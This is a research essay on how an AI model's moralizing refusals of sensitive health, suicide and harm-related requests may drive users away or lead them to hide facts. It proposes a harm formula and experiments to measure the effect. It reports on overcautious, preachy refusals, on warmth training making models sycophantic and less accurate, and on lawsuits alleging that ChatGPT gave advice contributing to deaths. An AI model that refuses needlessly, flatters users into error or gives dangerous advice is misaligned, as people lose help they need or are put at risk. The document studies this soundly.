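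Next, the assistant should say exactly what it won't do, such as "I can't tell you when your next dose would be safe." The user then knows which question is still open and can take it to someone else. This advice rests mostly on common sense and the worry that people mistake a vague answer for a complete one. One of the women Tang and colleagues interviewed also preferred refusals she could recognize as refusals.

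The assistant can then add the safety information: "Don't take the lorazepam tonight. With alcohol, even your usual dose can slow your breathing dangerously." The pharmacology behind this warning is much better established than the psychology. The command may irritate some people, since forceful language provokes a little reactance, but someone about to take a tablet should be in no doubt about what to do.

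Finally, the assistant should give a next step that fits the situation. A user who has already swallowed the tablet needs to know when to call an ambulance, but otherwise the question can wait for a pharmacist. The evidence for this is research on shame, none of it involving chatbots, in which people behaved more constructively when they could still put things right.

Because the danger is immediate, the warning should come first:

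> "Don't take the lorazepam tonight. With alcohol, even your usual dose can slow your breathing dangerously. If you have already taken it and feel very drowsy or short of breath, call an ambulance now. I can't tell you when your next dose would be safe, but a pharmacist can, so please ring one in the morning."

This version is kinder and firmer than the original, which condemned the mixture but never told the person not to take the tablet, or why. Most of the improvement, though, comes from the added content rather than the change of tone.

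### When courtesy grates

Polite wording can itself sound like scolding. In *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots* (Bowman, Cooney and colleagues, 2024), 39 people tried three mood-tracking chatbots: one direct, one formal and apologetic, and one friendly and personal. Many participants found the apologetic chatbot, which opened with "sorry to bother you", condescending, sarcastic or passive-aggressive. It did no better than the direct one on any of nine measures, such as trust and satisfaction.

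The friendly chatbot did better than the direct one on eight of the nine, but its apparent interest made some people suspicious. One asked, "What are you doing with my data?" None of these chatbots refused anything, and participants were acting out scenarios, so reactions to a real refusal could be stronger or weaker. The results still suggest that bringing back the apologies that refusals contained in 2024 would be a poor substitute for removing the judgment.

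Referrals have a similar problem. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed felt dismissed by advice to see a professional, and a rule that every refusal must include a referral will produce some that don't fit the request. When an American asks about getting a weapon, the PsychoSafe prompt has the model offer the 988 crisis line. That could save someone who wants a gun to end their own life, but it would confuse someone who wants one for hunting. A referral is easier to accept when the user can see what it is for. "A pharmacist can tell you how long to wait" gives the user a reason to call that "please seek professional help" lacks.

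### Warmth and accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that making a model warmer, which developers might try in order to stop it preaching, can make its answers less accurate. The researchers fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on replies from real conversations that had been rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then compared each model with its original on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

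The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the paper's average for any of the four tests. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 12.1 points when the user combined an emotional remark with a mistaken belief. The person with the lorazepam could easily do the latter by writing, "I feel awful and I just want to sleep. One tablet should be fine, shouldn't it?"

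The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives a medical example. Most models will confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer model might call it "an interesting response".

A reply can drop the judgment without adding warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The rewritten lorazepam reply is closer to the cold style than to the warm one, so it shouldn't bring the same increase in errors.

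*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, found that five models answered factual questions less accurately after being trained for warmth. On a separate test, the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Warmth therefore seems more likely to make the advice in a refusal less accurate than to make refusals less frequent. Instructing a model to be warm may do less harm than retraining it, since the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent in two models that were only given instructions. All five models are old by now, and a developer could train for warmth and accuracy together, so the size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain.

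### When a soft limit becomes permission

Users may also not recognize a gently worded limit as a limit. If an assistant wrote only that it is "best to be careful" with alcohol and sedatives, a tired person could take one tablet instead of two and think they were being careful. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The most cited cases are lawsuits, in which the alleged failure is usually much worse than soft wording.

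Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), his parents allege in a lawsuit that he died from combining alcohol, kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects) and Xanax, a benzodiazepine. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the chatbot allegedly suggested he could also take Benadryl.

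The complaint describes a user who trusted the assistant completely. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that he once told his mother ChatGPT "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet. His parents also allege that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged, according to PPC Land's *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son* (2026).

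In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, filed another suit. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping the drug that controlled her seizures, and that this contributed to her death. The complaint says she went from 400 milligrams a day to none. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim about the cause of her death.

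Other families have sued over suicides. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his son to kill himself. His case is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The deaths are real, but ChatGPT's contribution to them is still only alleged. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The number of suits doesn't settle ChatGPT's contribution either. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints in a single week in October, but the states' suits were coordinated and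 share large passages of text.

If the allegations about Nelson and Wan are true, their cases are a strong reason to avoid accommodation but little reason to moralize, because both people needed a clear limit and an accurate warning, which an assistant can give without reproach. "Don't take Xanax on top of kratom and alcohol" would have been enough of a refusal.

Lawsuits also give a lopsided view of the risks. When an assistant gives dangerous advice, a grieving family can take the transcript to a lawyer. But when it lectures someone who then closes the window and guesses, the transcript ends with a refusal, and hardly anyone would think to sue over it. A developer that learned only from lawsuits would therefore miss most of the harm done by withholding help.

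### Requests to hurt someone else

The case for a neutral tone is weaker when the user wants to harm another person. Driving away someone who is asking about their own medication leaves that person at risk, but driving away someone who wants to stalk a former partner may protect the partner, unless another source is more willing to help. A carefully neutral reply could also suggest that the assistant objects only because of a company rule.

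Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's policy as follows: once a user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should disengage and refuse courteously, even if the information would otherwise be harmless. PsychoSafe's refusals, by contrast, include a moral message in a supportive tone. Those about sexual crimes are meant to stress consent, responsibility and the protection of potential victims.

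If a user asks how to track an ex-girlfriend's phone without her knowledge, an assistant could reply, "I won't help with that. Following her without her consent is wrong, and it could put her in danger." This is a moralizing refusal under the definition used here, but it seems appropriate. The assistant condemns the act and says who would be hurt, without guessing at the user's character or mental health. The argument for this reply is mainly ethical, since it is far from clear that a machine's disapproval would stop a determined stalker.

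An assistant may mistake a harmless request for a harmful one, as PsychoSafe's fine-tuned model did. Someone who asks how phone tracking works, for example, may be afraid that a former partner is tracking them. Open disapproval is safest when the user has stated an intent to harm. When the purpose is unclear, an assistant can withhold the tracking instructions and explain how to check one's own phone for tracking, without accusing the user.

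## How large could the harm be, and for whom?

Nobody has measured how much harm moralizing refusals do, but a simple formula shows what the answer depends on. It compares a set of moralizing refusals with the same refusals stripped of judgment:

extra harm = *N* × *t* × (*w* × *k* − *a* × *p*)

*N* is the number of moralizing refusals, and *t* is the extra share of users who leave because of the tone. Of these users, a share *w* reach a worse source, which adds a risk *k*, and a share *a* give up a dangerous plan that carried a risk *p*.

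Every number in this example is invented. Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 moralizing refusals, and the moralizing raises the share of users who leave from 20% to 28%, so it drives away 80 more people than neutral wording would. A quarter of them reach a worse source, where their risk of serious harm is one percentage point higher. The expected result is 0.2 extra serious harms, or one for every 5,000 moralizing refusals.

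Now suppose that 8 of the 80 also abandon something that carried a 3% risk of serious harm. That would prevent 0.24 harms on average, so moralizing would then prevent 0.04 more harms than it causes.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one invented input at a time and leaves the others alone. A positive number means that moralizing does net harm.

| Input | Starting value | Net harm if halved | Net harm if doubled | Sign changes at |
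|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra leaving because of tone (*t*) | 8 points | −0.02 | −0.08 | Never |
| Leavers who reach a worse source (*w*) | 25% | −0.14 | +0.16 | 30% |
| Added risk there (*k*) | 1 point | −0.14 | +0.16 | 1.2 points |
| Leavers who drop a dangerous plan (*a*) | 10% | +0.08 | −0.28 | 8.3% |
| Risk the plan carried (*p*) | 3% | +0.08 | −0.28 | 2.5% |

A developer can't tell whether preaching does net harm just from how many more users leave because of it, which is what critics of preachy assistants tend to worry about. That number affects the size of the total effect, but not whether the effect is harmful or beneficial.

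In practice, the two risks probably matter more than any of the shares, because they vary so much from one request to another. The added risk could be close to zero for someone with an embarrassing rash and many times higher for someone about to take a sedative after four drinks. The share who reach a worse source can't exceed 100%, which is only four times the invented value. Halving and doubling the inputs doesn't reflect this difference in range, and it makes the two inputs for dropped plans look the most important.

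The formula also omits possible harm to two groups. The first is the 52 of the 80 extra leavers who neither reach a worse source nor drop a plan, whom the example assumes come to no harm. If half of them guessed the answer, and guessing added half a point of risk, that would cause another 0.13 harms. The second group is the 720 users who stay. If the judgment led 20 of them to hide a fact that mattered, raising each one's risk by a point, that would cause 0.2 harms, as many as all the diversion to worse sources. Either addition would make moralizing harmful again. Since the evidence that judgment makes people hide things is stronger than the evidence that it keeps them away, an estimate based only on leavers probably misses much of the harm.

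### How many people bring sensitive matters to assistants

Even tiny risks add up because so many people now use assistants for health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. If one in 1,000 of them got a moralizing refusal (another invented figure), there would be 40,000 such refusals a day. At the rates in the example, they would cause 8 harms a day and prevent 9.6.

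Most health questions aren't shameful, but many people use chatbots for the ones that are. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 34% use chatbots for health, and 18% use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

In a Gallup survey described in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 18% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Pew's 18% is a share of all adults, a much larger group, so the match is a coincidence.

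KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 16% of adults, and 28% of those under 30, had asked AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. People in the most distress seem to do it most. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with their mental health, as have almost half of those in severe distress.

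Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2% of American adolescents use chatbots when they feel sad, nervous or stressed, and that most of those who do don't tell their parents. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of adolescents in England have used chatbots for mental health support. Feeling stressed is much more common than wanting mental health support, which may explain a good part of the gap.

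The best-known figure on suicide comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000 would flag about 800,000 people by mistake, two-thirds of that total.

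Few of these conversations seem to end in refusal. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as emotional or personal. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. Because that figure includes times when Claude challenged a user's harsh remarks about themselves, outright refusals were even rarer. The data come from Claude models of early 2025, and other companies' assistants may refuse more.

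Much less is known about where users would otherwise go. In a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, about 6% sought personal guidance, and 27% of those were about health and wellness. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as family or professionals. But Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges that transcripts can't show whom users would have asked instead, and estimating *w* requires knowing that.

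Social media is one likely alternative. In a June poll, KFF (2026) found that 31% of American adults use it for health information at least monthly, about the same share as use AI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, 64% of people who get health information from social media say they often don't follow up with a provider, while 42% of those who asked AI about their physical health didn't follow up. So social media may be the worse source, but the two polls used different questions, and some of these people didn't need a doctor.

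### Five kinds of request

These judgments are about the effect of tone alone. They exclude the harm a refusal prevents by withholding instructions, but include any further harm the moralizing prevents.

| Kind of request | Probably large | Probably small | Likely effect of moralizing | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety | Hiding facts, added risk | Plans dropped because of the judgment | Harmful | Moderate |
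| Suicidal thoughts | Added risk | Plans dropped because of the judgment | Harmful | Moderate |
| Eating disorders | Share who reach a worse source | Plans dropped because of the judgment | Harmful | Low |
| Stigmatized sexual health questions | Leaving, hiding facts | Added risk in most cases | Slightly harmful | Fairly high |
| Plans to hurt others | Harm avoided by each dropped plan | Share who drop a plan | Unknown | Very low |

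**Drug safety.** Questions about medicines are common, and 46% of recent users in the Gallup survey had asked AI about side effects. Most of those questions are innocent, and no survey cited here counts people who ask about illegal drugs or about mixing drugs with alcohol. For that smaller group, the most harm probably comes from concealment, since about half of the addiction patients surveyed in Frankfurt had long hidden their substance use from medical staff.

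Leaving the assistant may matter less, because a web search will often turn up a sound warning. Moralizing might frighten a few people out of taking the tablet, but a plain warning should do that at least as well. It is therefore fairly clear that moralizing does more harm than good, although the harm could be anything from trivial to serious.

**Suicidal thoughts.** Even if only a few people with suicidal thoughts leave after a moralizing refusal, the harm could be great because some of them are in immediate danger. The risk varies enormously within this group. One professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues explained that clinicians ask whether a person has a plan, the intent to carry it out and the means to do so, and become more concerned with each yes.

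Refusing to describe a method may save a life, but nothing suggests that adding a reproach helps. Someone who only wants to talk hasn't asked for anything that needs refusing, and a judgmental reply might end the only conversation they are having. KFF found that fewer than half (42%) of people who had used AI for mental health followed up with a professional. But Sandle reports that AI is supplementing other sources of help for teenagers in England, not replacing them. If the same is true of people in crisis, many would still have someone to turn to after a bad reply.

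**Eating disorders.** Anthropic's 2025 analysis found that requests for dangerous weight-loss advice often met pushback, so refusals may be fairly common. The rest of the estimate is mostly guesswork. A user who leaves can find online communities that encourage extreme dieting and could spend months in them, so both the share of users who reach a worse source and the added risk may be high. Shame is also a common part of these illnesses.

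A judgment might deter someone from crash dieting before a wedding. It seems much less likely to stop someone with an eating disorder, because the illness isn't a single plan that a person can drop. An assistant often can't tell from a question about calories which of the two is asking.

**Stigmatized sexual health questions.** Someone who asks about a discharge or a missed pill usually has no dangerous plan to abandon, so the last part of the formula is close to zero and the direction of the effect is clearer than for any other kind of request. These users often chose a chatbot because they expected it not to judge them, so they may be quick to leave or change what they tell it if it does.

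The added risk is usually small, because accurate information is easy to find. It can be large when time matters, as with emergency contraception or the drugs that prevent HIV after exposure, which work only if people take them within days. The main reason to doubt that moralizing raises the risk is that an offended user might go to a clinic and get better help. Pew asked about health topics in general, so its 18% is only an upper limit on the share of Americans who use chatbots for sexual questions they find hard to discuss.

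When a user plans to hurt someone else, the person at risk is not the user, and the formula can easily favour moralizing. If the plan has a 30% chance of seriously hurting someone and the other invented inputs stay the same, the judgment would do net good if it persuaded just one leaver in 120 to drop the plan.

It is unknown whether moralizing persuades even that many people. A determined person can turn to a model without safeguards, but would probably do so after a polite refusal too. If the assistant mistakes a victim or a writer for someone who intends harm, moralizing can only hurt them.

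### People with high shame

An average can hide a small group that bears a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose that 100 of the users in the invented example of 1,000 refusals are deeply ashamed, and that the judgment raises the share who leave by 35 percentage points among them but by only 5 points among the other 900. The total is still 80 extra users leaving, but 35 of them come from a tenth of the users.

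If using a worse source adds three points of risk for the ashamed group and one for everyone else, the extra harm rises from 0.2 to about 0.38. That is more than the 0.24 harms that moralizing prevented in the example, so moralizing again does net harm, although its average effect on leaving hasn't changed.

There is some evidence for such a group. The Frankfurt patients who had internalized the most stigma were far more likely to have hidden their substance use, and in Gawel's figures, severely distressed people appear to be over-represented among those who ask AI about their mental health. But distress isn't the same as shame, and nobody has tested whether ashamed users are more likely to leave after a moralizing refusal.

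### People with poor access to care

People who can't easily see a doctor seem to rely more on assistants. KFF found that 30% of uninsured Americans had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of the insured, though this may be partly because uninsured people tend to be younger. Among people with incomes below $40,000 who had used AI for health, 32% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider. Distance is also a barrier, and OpenAI counted more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from parts of the United States more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital.

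For these users, "see a doctor" may be useless advice, and fewer of those who leave will end up somewhere better, so the added risk is probably higher. But the extra leaving could be lower, because people with nowhere else to go may put up with a lecture, as the hepatitis C patients in South Africa put up with contempt. Those who stay might hide things, which the basic formula doesn't count.

People who can get care may sometimes be better off without the assistant. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider because of what AI told them. If moralizing had annoyed a few of them into closing the chat and keeping the appointment, they would have benefited.

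### People who meet repeated refusals

Someone with a long-running problem may get many refusals. If each one had the invented effect, 20% of the remaining users would leave after a neutral refusal and 28% after a moralizing one. The gap in the total share of users who had left would grow from 8 percentage points after one refusal to about 14 after three or four, then shrink because most users in both groups would already have left.

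That calculation assumes people react the same way every time, but the interviews by Tang and colleagues suggest otherwise. One man came to see being shut down as a sign that he was getting too worked up, and said realizing this made him feel better. The woman who disliked "camouflaged" refusals minded them more as she learned to spot them. She also said that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad", so she had a strong reason to stay however often it refused her. For users like her, the harm would be that they stopped telling the assistant certain things, which a count of users who left would miss.

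## How could the effect be measured?

Researchers could measure the effect of moralizing by giving people refusals that contain the same help but differ in tone, then comparing what they do next. A few hundred participants are enough to measure how people feel about the refusals. Detecting a small change in serious harm would take millions of refusals, and only the companies behind the most popular assistants handle that many.

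The quantity to estimate is:

effect of tone = *Y*(moralizing, same content) − *Y*(neutral, same content)

*Y* is the average of a later outcome, such as the share of users who open a page of safety advice. The average should include everyone who received the reply, even those who never noticed its tone. People who notice a judgment may have been more ashamed to begin with, so analyzing only them would mix the effect of the tone with the effect of their shame.

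### A two-by-two experiment

The simplest convincing design varies tone and useful content separately, which gives four versions of the refusal. Chance decides which version each participant gets.

| Tone | Without safety advice | With safety advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "I can't tell you what dose would be safe. You have asked me about a medicine and about drinking alcohol." | The same, then: "Don't take the lorazepam tonight, because with alcohol it can slow your breathing. A pharmacist can advise you tomorrow." |
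| Moralizing | "I can't tell you what dose would be safe. That is an irresponsible question, and you ought to know better." | The same, then: "Don't take the lorazepam tonight, because with alcohol it can slow your breathing. A pharmacist can advise you tomorrow." |

The second sentence sets the tone. It has 11 words in both versions, so length can't explain a difference in their effects. The moralizing sentence criticizes the question without mentioning the mixture, because "mixing drink and pills is irresponsible" would also hint at a danger, which is useful information.

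Each column gives one estimate of the effect of tone. If moralizing does less harm in the right-hand column, the advice is reducing the effect of the judgment, as the research on shame would predict. If it does more harm there, people may be skipping good advice because of the moralizing sentence before it. All four replies could have a button below them that links to the same page of safety information, which would protect the participants and let the researchers count clicks in every group.

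The wording needs checking before the experiment starts. A separate group of readers could rate how strongly each reply suggests that the user did something wrong and how much useful information it contains. Replies in the two tones should differ on the first rating but match on the second. Li and colleagues' coding scheme can screen drafts, but ordinary readers have to confirm that they notice the judgment. Participants should answer these questions only at the end, because asking earlier would draw their attention to the tone.

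In their experiment on refusals, Nahar and colleagues wrote the replies in advance and displayed them with a typing animation, so the system seemed live but every participant in a group saw the same words.

Researchers have already tested small wording changes on people who were actually seeking help. In *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) showed Google ads for a support website to Australians whose searches suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. Three ads mentioned suicide, and three matched ads of almost the same length did not. Among people who searched for phrases like "feeling so alone", mentioning suicide cut the share who clicked from 5.11% to 2.77%. Among people who searched for help with suicidal thoughts, it raised the share from 6.33% to 8.85%.

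The two sets of ads ran five months apart, so something other than the wording may explain part of these differences. Still, the reversal suggests that an average over all users could be close to zero even if a judgment drives some people away and prompts others to act. Researchers studying tone should therefore record how ashamed or distressed participants are before they see the reply, and decide in advance which groups to compare.

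### Six outcomes, from near to far

The outcomes that are easiest to record come soon after the refusal, and the ones that matter most come later.

| Outcome | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | The conversation | The new version may add a vital fact or leave one out |
| Abandoning the chat | The time of the last message | The user may have given up or may have learned enough |
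| Disclosing context | The conversation and a separate record of the truth | Someone with nothing to tell looks like someone who is hiding something |
| Opening an offered resource | Clicks | People may click and not read, or read the number and ring it without clicking |
| Next source used | Browsing records or a follow-up question | A talk with a friend leaves no trace |
| Harm | Health records or later reports | Serious harm is rare and has many causes |

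A company that tracks only the number of messages could mistake stuck users for satisfied ones. Kireyev counted any further message, even an empty one, as a sign that the user had stayed. Among users who had sent risky prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals appeared to raise the share who stayed by 8.2 percentage points, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a fall. But 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty, and sending an empty message made the model try again.

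A user leaving the chat is just as hard to interpret. Shi, Gu and Zhu studied the browsing records of American households in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. When no recorded visit followed, the user might have had a good answer, given up, or gone to a site in a way that the records didn't link to ChatGPT.

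Disclosure is probably the best near outcome to measure, because there is evidence that people who expect judgment hide things. Measuring it requires knowing what each person had to disclose. Participants could fill in a confidential questionnaire about their drinking and medicines a week before talking to the assistant, and the researchers could then see who tells the assistant the same facts.

The experiment could also invite users to explain their requests. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before it refused. If every version of the refusal ended with "Is there anything else I should know?", the researchers could count how many people answered honestly. But asking this might reduce the harm of moralizing, so the experiment would understate the harm of a moralizing refusal that doesn't include the question.

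Ratings of fairness are a poor substitute for any of these outcomes. When Zheng and colleagues asked participants how an assistant should behave, the kind of reply they had just seen explained about 22% of the variation in their ethical judgments, while whether they were playing a user with good or bad intentions explained 0.04%. Asking users whether a refusal was justified therefore measures how the assistant replied more than whether it was right.

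### How many people it would take

Suppose that 5% of users open the safety page after one version of a refusal and 6% after the other. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

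The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 5% and 6%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,150 people in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Resource use from 5% to 6% | 8,150 |
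| Resource use from 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 |
| Serious harm from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000 | 431,000 |
| Serious harm from 1.0 to 1.1 per 1,000 | 1.64 million |

The second row shows what happens if the tone raises or lowers resource use by a full point, but only among the half of users who notice it. The third row matches the 0.2 extra harms per 1,000 refusals in the earlier invented example.

A starting rate of 5% is realistic for a link people see while looking for something else. Onie and colleagues found click rates of about 3% to 9%. *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* reports an average click rate of 6.9% per search term for a campaign about storing guns and medicines safely. People who searched about suicidal thoughts clicked the least, so a study of those at the greatest risk may need even more participants.

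Testing whether safety advice reduces the effect of moralizing also requires a large sample, because it means comparing that effect with and without the advice. If moralizing raised an outcome from 5% to 6% without advice and had no effect with advice, the experiment would need about 15,600 people for each of the four versions of the refusal, or 62,400 in all.

Existing experiments are much too small to measure this effect. Nahar and colleagues' study had 599 participants, which was plenty to detect small differences in satisfaction. But an experiment with two groups of 300 could reliably detect a rise in resource use from 5% only if it reached at least about 11%.

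Refusals are also rare. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), about 2.5% of replies in one large public collection of chatbot conversations were refusals, and fewer than 1% in another. Collecting 16,300 refusals, enough for two groups of 8,150, would take about 650,000 replies at the higher rate and more than 1.6 million at the lower one. Only some of those refusals would concern anything shameful.

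Repeated use by the same people also makes a large log less informative. Kireyev's GPT-3.5-turbo group included 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users, some of whom returned many times. Accounting for this made the margin of error more than six times as wide, so those conversations were about as informative as 700 from separate people. An experiment should assign each user, not each conversation, to one tone.

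A company the size of OpenAI could still reach the numbers in the last row of the table. At the invented rate of 40,000 refusals a day used earlier, it would reach the required 3.3 million in about 12 weeks. Finding out which of those people later came to harm would be far harder.

### Model updates as natural experiments

When a developer changes how its assistant refuses, researchers can compare users before and after the change. Other things may change at the same time, such as the season or the news, so they also need a comparison group that the update didn't reach:

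effect = (after − before, updated group) − (after − before, comparison group)

The subtraction gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update.

Shi and colleagues used this method to study whether AI search replaces ordinary search. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. The researchers compared households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account with households that had used Google's Gemini. The first group used ChatGPT more afterward, but its use of conventional search engines did not clearly change overall. But among households that had searched relatively little before, conventional searches fell by 3.71 a week, or 36%.

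*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied the same method to the social media posts of people who use AI companions, and checked that these users and the control groups had followed similar trends beforehand. A weaker design compares everyone who comments before an update with everyone who comments after it. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) did this with reviews of different versions of Character AI, a companion app. It didn't follow individual users, so a change in the reviews might mean only that different people wrote them.

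The main source of bias in a before-and-after study is that updates rarely change tone alone. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, sent scripted messages about suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots, then turned down the help they suggested. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. If a newer version also preached less and fewer of its users then called a crisis line, researchers could wrongly blame the gentler tone. GPT-5.3 Instant would be hard to study this way because OpenAI aimed to cut needless refusals as well as preaching.

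Researchers may not know when a model's behavior changed. Dai and colleagues, who regularly rerun the same prompts, found changes that OpenAI had not announced. In early September 2025, for example, GPT-5 began refusing to repeat text about medication abortion. Anyone studying tone would need to run similar tests repeatedly and code the replies for judgmental language each time.

A single model can answer similar prompts differently by chance, and comparing those answers avoids the problem of updates. Kireyev used this variation to study refusals and suggests using it to study other features of a reply, such as how much it hedges. The same method could be used to study tone. Labelling the replies would be cheap, since Kireyev paid about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations to identify refusals.

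The prompts must be closely matched, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, Koala-13b, refusals seemed to cut the share of users who stayed by 21 percentage points, but by only 3 after Kireyev adjusted for the prompts. Matching prompts would still leave a bias if moralizing refusals are longer or more helpful than neutral ones. Compared with answers from one version of GPT-4, terse refusals cut the share who stayed by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. The method also fails if a model almost always refuses in the same style. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, moralizes so often that there would be few neutral refusals to compare.

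### Browsing panels and follow-up surveys

To find out where users go after a refusal, researchers need people who agree to share their browsing. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a browser extension that has collected such records from more than 1,000 volunteers, who also answer surveys. Unless a privacy rule prevents it, the extension saves each page as the participant saw it, which could include the refusal. Shi and colleagues used a commercial panel with at least 168,000 active households a month, but it didn't include the text of people's prompts.

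Panels are likely to miss the visits that matter most. The extension lets users switch on a private mode for 15 minutes at a time and hides the addresses of some sensitive sites. Someone who has just felt judged may be especially likely to use the private mode. Moralizing could then send more people to worse sources while the panel recorded fewer such visits. Neither panel covers phones, and people who agree to install tracking software may be less easily embarrassed than most.

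A panel of 1,000 is also small. If every member received one sensitive refusal a month, collecting 16,300 refusals would take about 16 months.

A follow-up survey can cover things that browsing data doesn't show, such as whether the person spoke to a friend or took the tablet. A few weeks after the refusal, researchers could ask a version of Pollini and colleagues' question about needing health care and not seeking it. They would have to ask about refusals and care separately, since someone who has just described being lectured may then blame the lecture for a missed appointment.

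The main source of bias is drop-out, as in Randles and Tracy's follow-up of newly sober drinkers. If a moralizing refusal put off the most ashamed users so much that they also ignored the survey, moralizing could look harmless.

Researchers can avoid this problem when the behaviour they are studying leaves a record. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) randomly assigned consenting Reddit users to talk with a chatbot about their toxic comments or to a control group, then tracked their activity on the site for a month. The conversations made no detectable difference to how much people posted, how toxic their comments were or whether moderators removed any. A single refusal is a smaller intervention than a conversation designed to change behaviour, so its effect may also be hard to detect a month later.

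### Counting calls to helplines

An assistant could refer users to a helpline through two links or extension numbers, one for each tone of refusal. The helpline would count the contacts that arrived through each, without needing to know who the callers were or what they had asked the assistant. If the assistant assigned the tones at random, the comparison would be a randomised experiment, and neither organisation would have to share its records with the other.

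The nearest published example is a stop-smoking service in Massachusetts that counted referrals by the kind of institution that sent them. *Integrating Tobacco Cessation Quitlines Into Health Care* reports that the share of referrals from doctors' practices rose from 2% to 13% after promotions for free nicotine patches. Helplines without such a system can ask callers where they heard of the service, as the helplines in *How Tobacco Quitline Callers in 38 US States Reported Hearing About Quitline* did, but some callers won't remember.

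Large effects are visible even in the total number of calls. *The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines* found that an American stop-smoking line received an average of 30,304 calls a week during a 2012 advertising campaign and 14,775 in the weeks just before and after. A change in an assistant's tone would probably have a much smaller effect, so the codes are needed to detect it.

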